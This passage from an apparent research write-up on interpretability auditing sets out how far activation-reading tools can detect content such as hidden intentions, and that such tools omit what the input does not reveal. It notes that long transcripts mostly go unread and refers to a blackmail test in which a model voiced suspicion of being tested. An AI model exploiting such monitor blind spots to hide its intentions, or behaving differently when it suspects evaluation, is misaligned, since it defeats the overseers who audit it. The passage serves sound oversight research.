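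Omissions are also harder to interpret if a tool that reads activations works mainly by recovering the input and adding its own knowledge, because it will tend to omit what the input doesn't reveal, such as a hidden intention. A detection rate measured on the topics of ordinary passages would then overstate how often the tool detects the content auditors care about most. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that a tool that reads activations can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle, and the paper's own tests include no such questions.

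### What an auditor may claim

A mention is a reason to investigate. If a theme recurs across tokens and the reader mentions it more often here than in comparable transcripts where it should be absent, an auditor can reasonably say that the activations probably encode something related to it. Names, numbers and quotations need checking against the transcript first. To claim that a concept affected the model's behaviour, the auditor has to change the concept in the activation and see whether the output changes.

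An auditor who knows beforehand which concepts matter can use probes to independently check what a description mentions and what it omits. Dingeto proposes making this easier by training the model under study to keep chosen content readable by a simple probe. After this training on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, an independent probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. The verbalizer still stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, so the probe remained useful for finding what the description left out.

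When a description omits a concept, an auditor can conclude only that the reader didn't name it at the tokens and layer examined. A stronger conclusion requires a detection rate for that concept, measured on activations known to contain it at a similar strength and alongside similar competing content. The auditor also has to report how much of the transcript was read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so much of a long transcript usually goes unread.

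A defensible report on the blackmail test would give the number of transcripts in which none of the 50 descriptions mentioned awareness, and the number of those in which the model had voiced suspicion anyway. The second number is a count of known misses. Without it, a reader could easily take the first as the number of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing.
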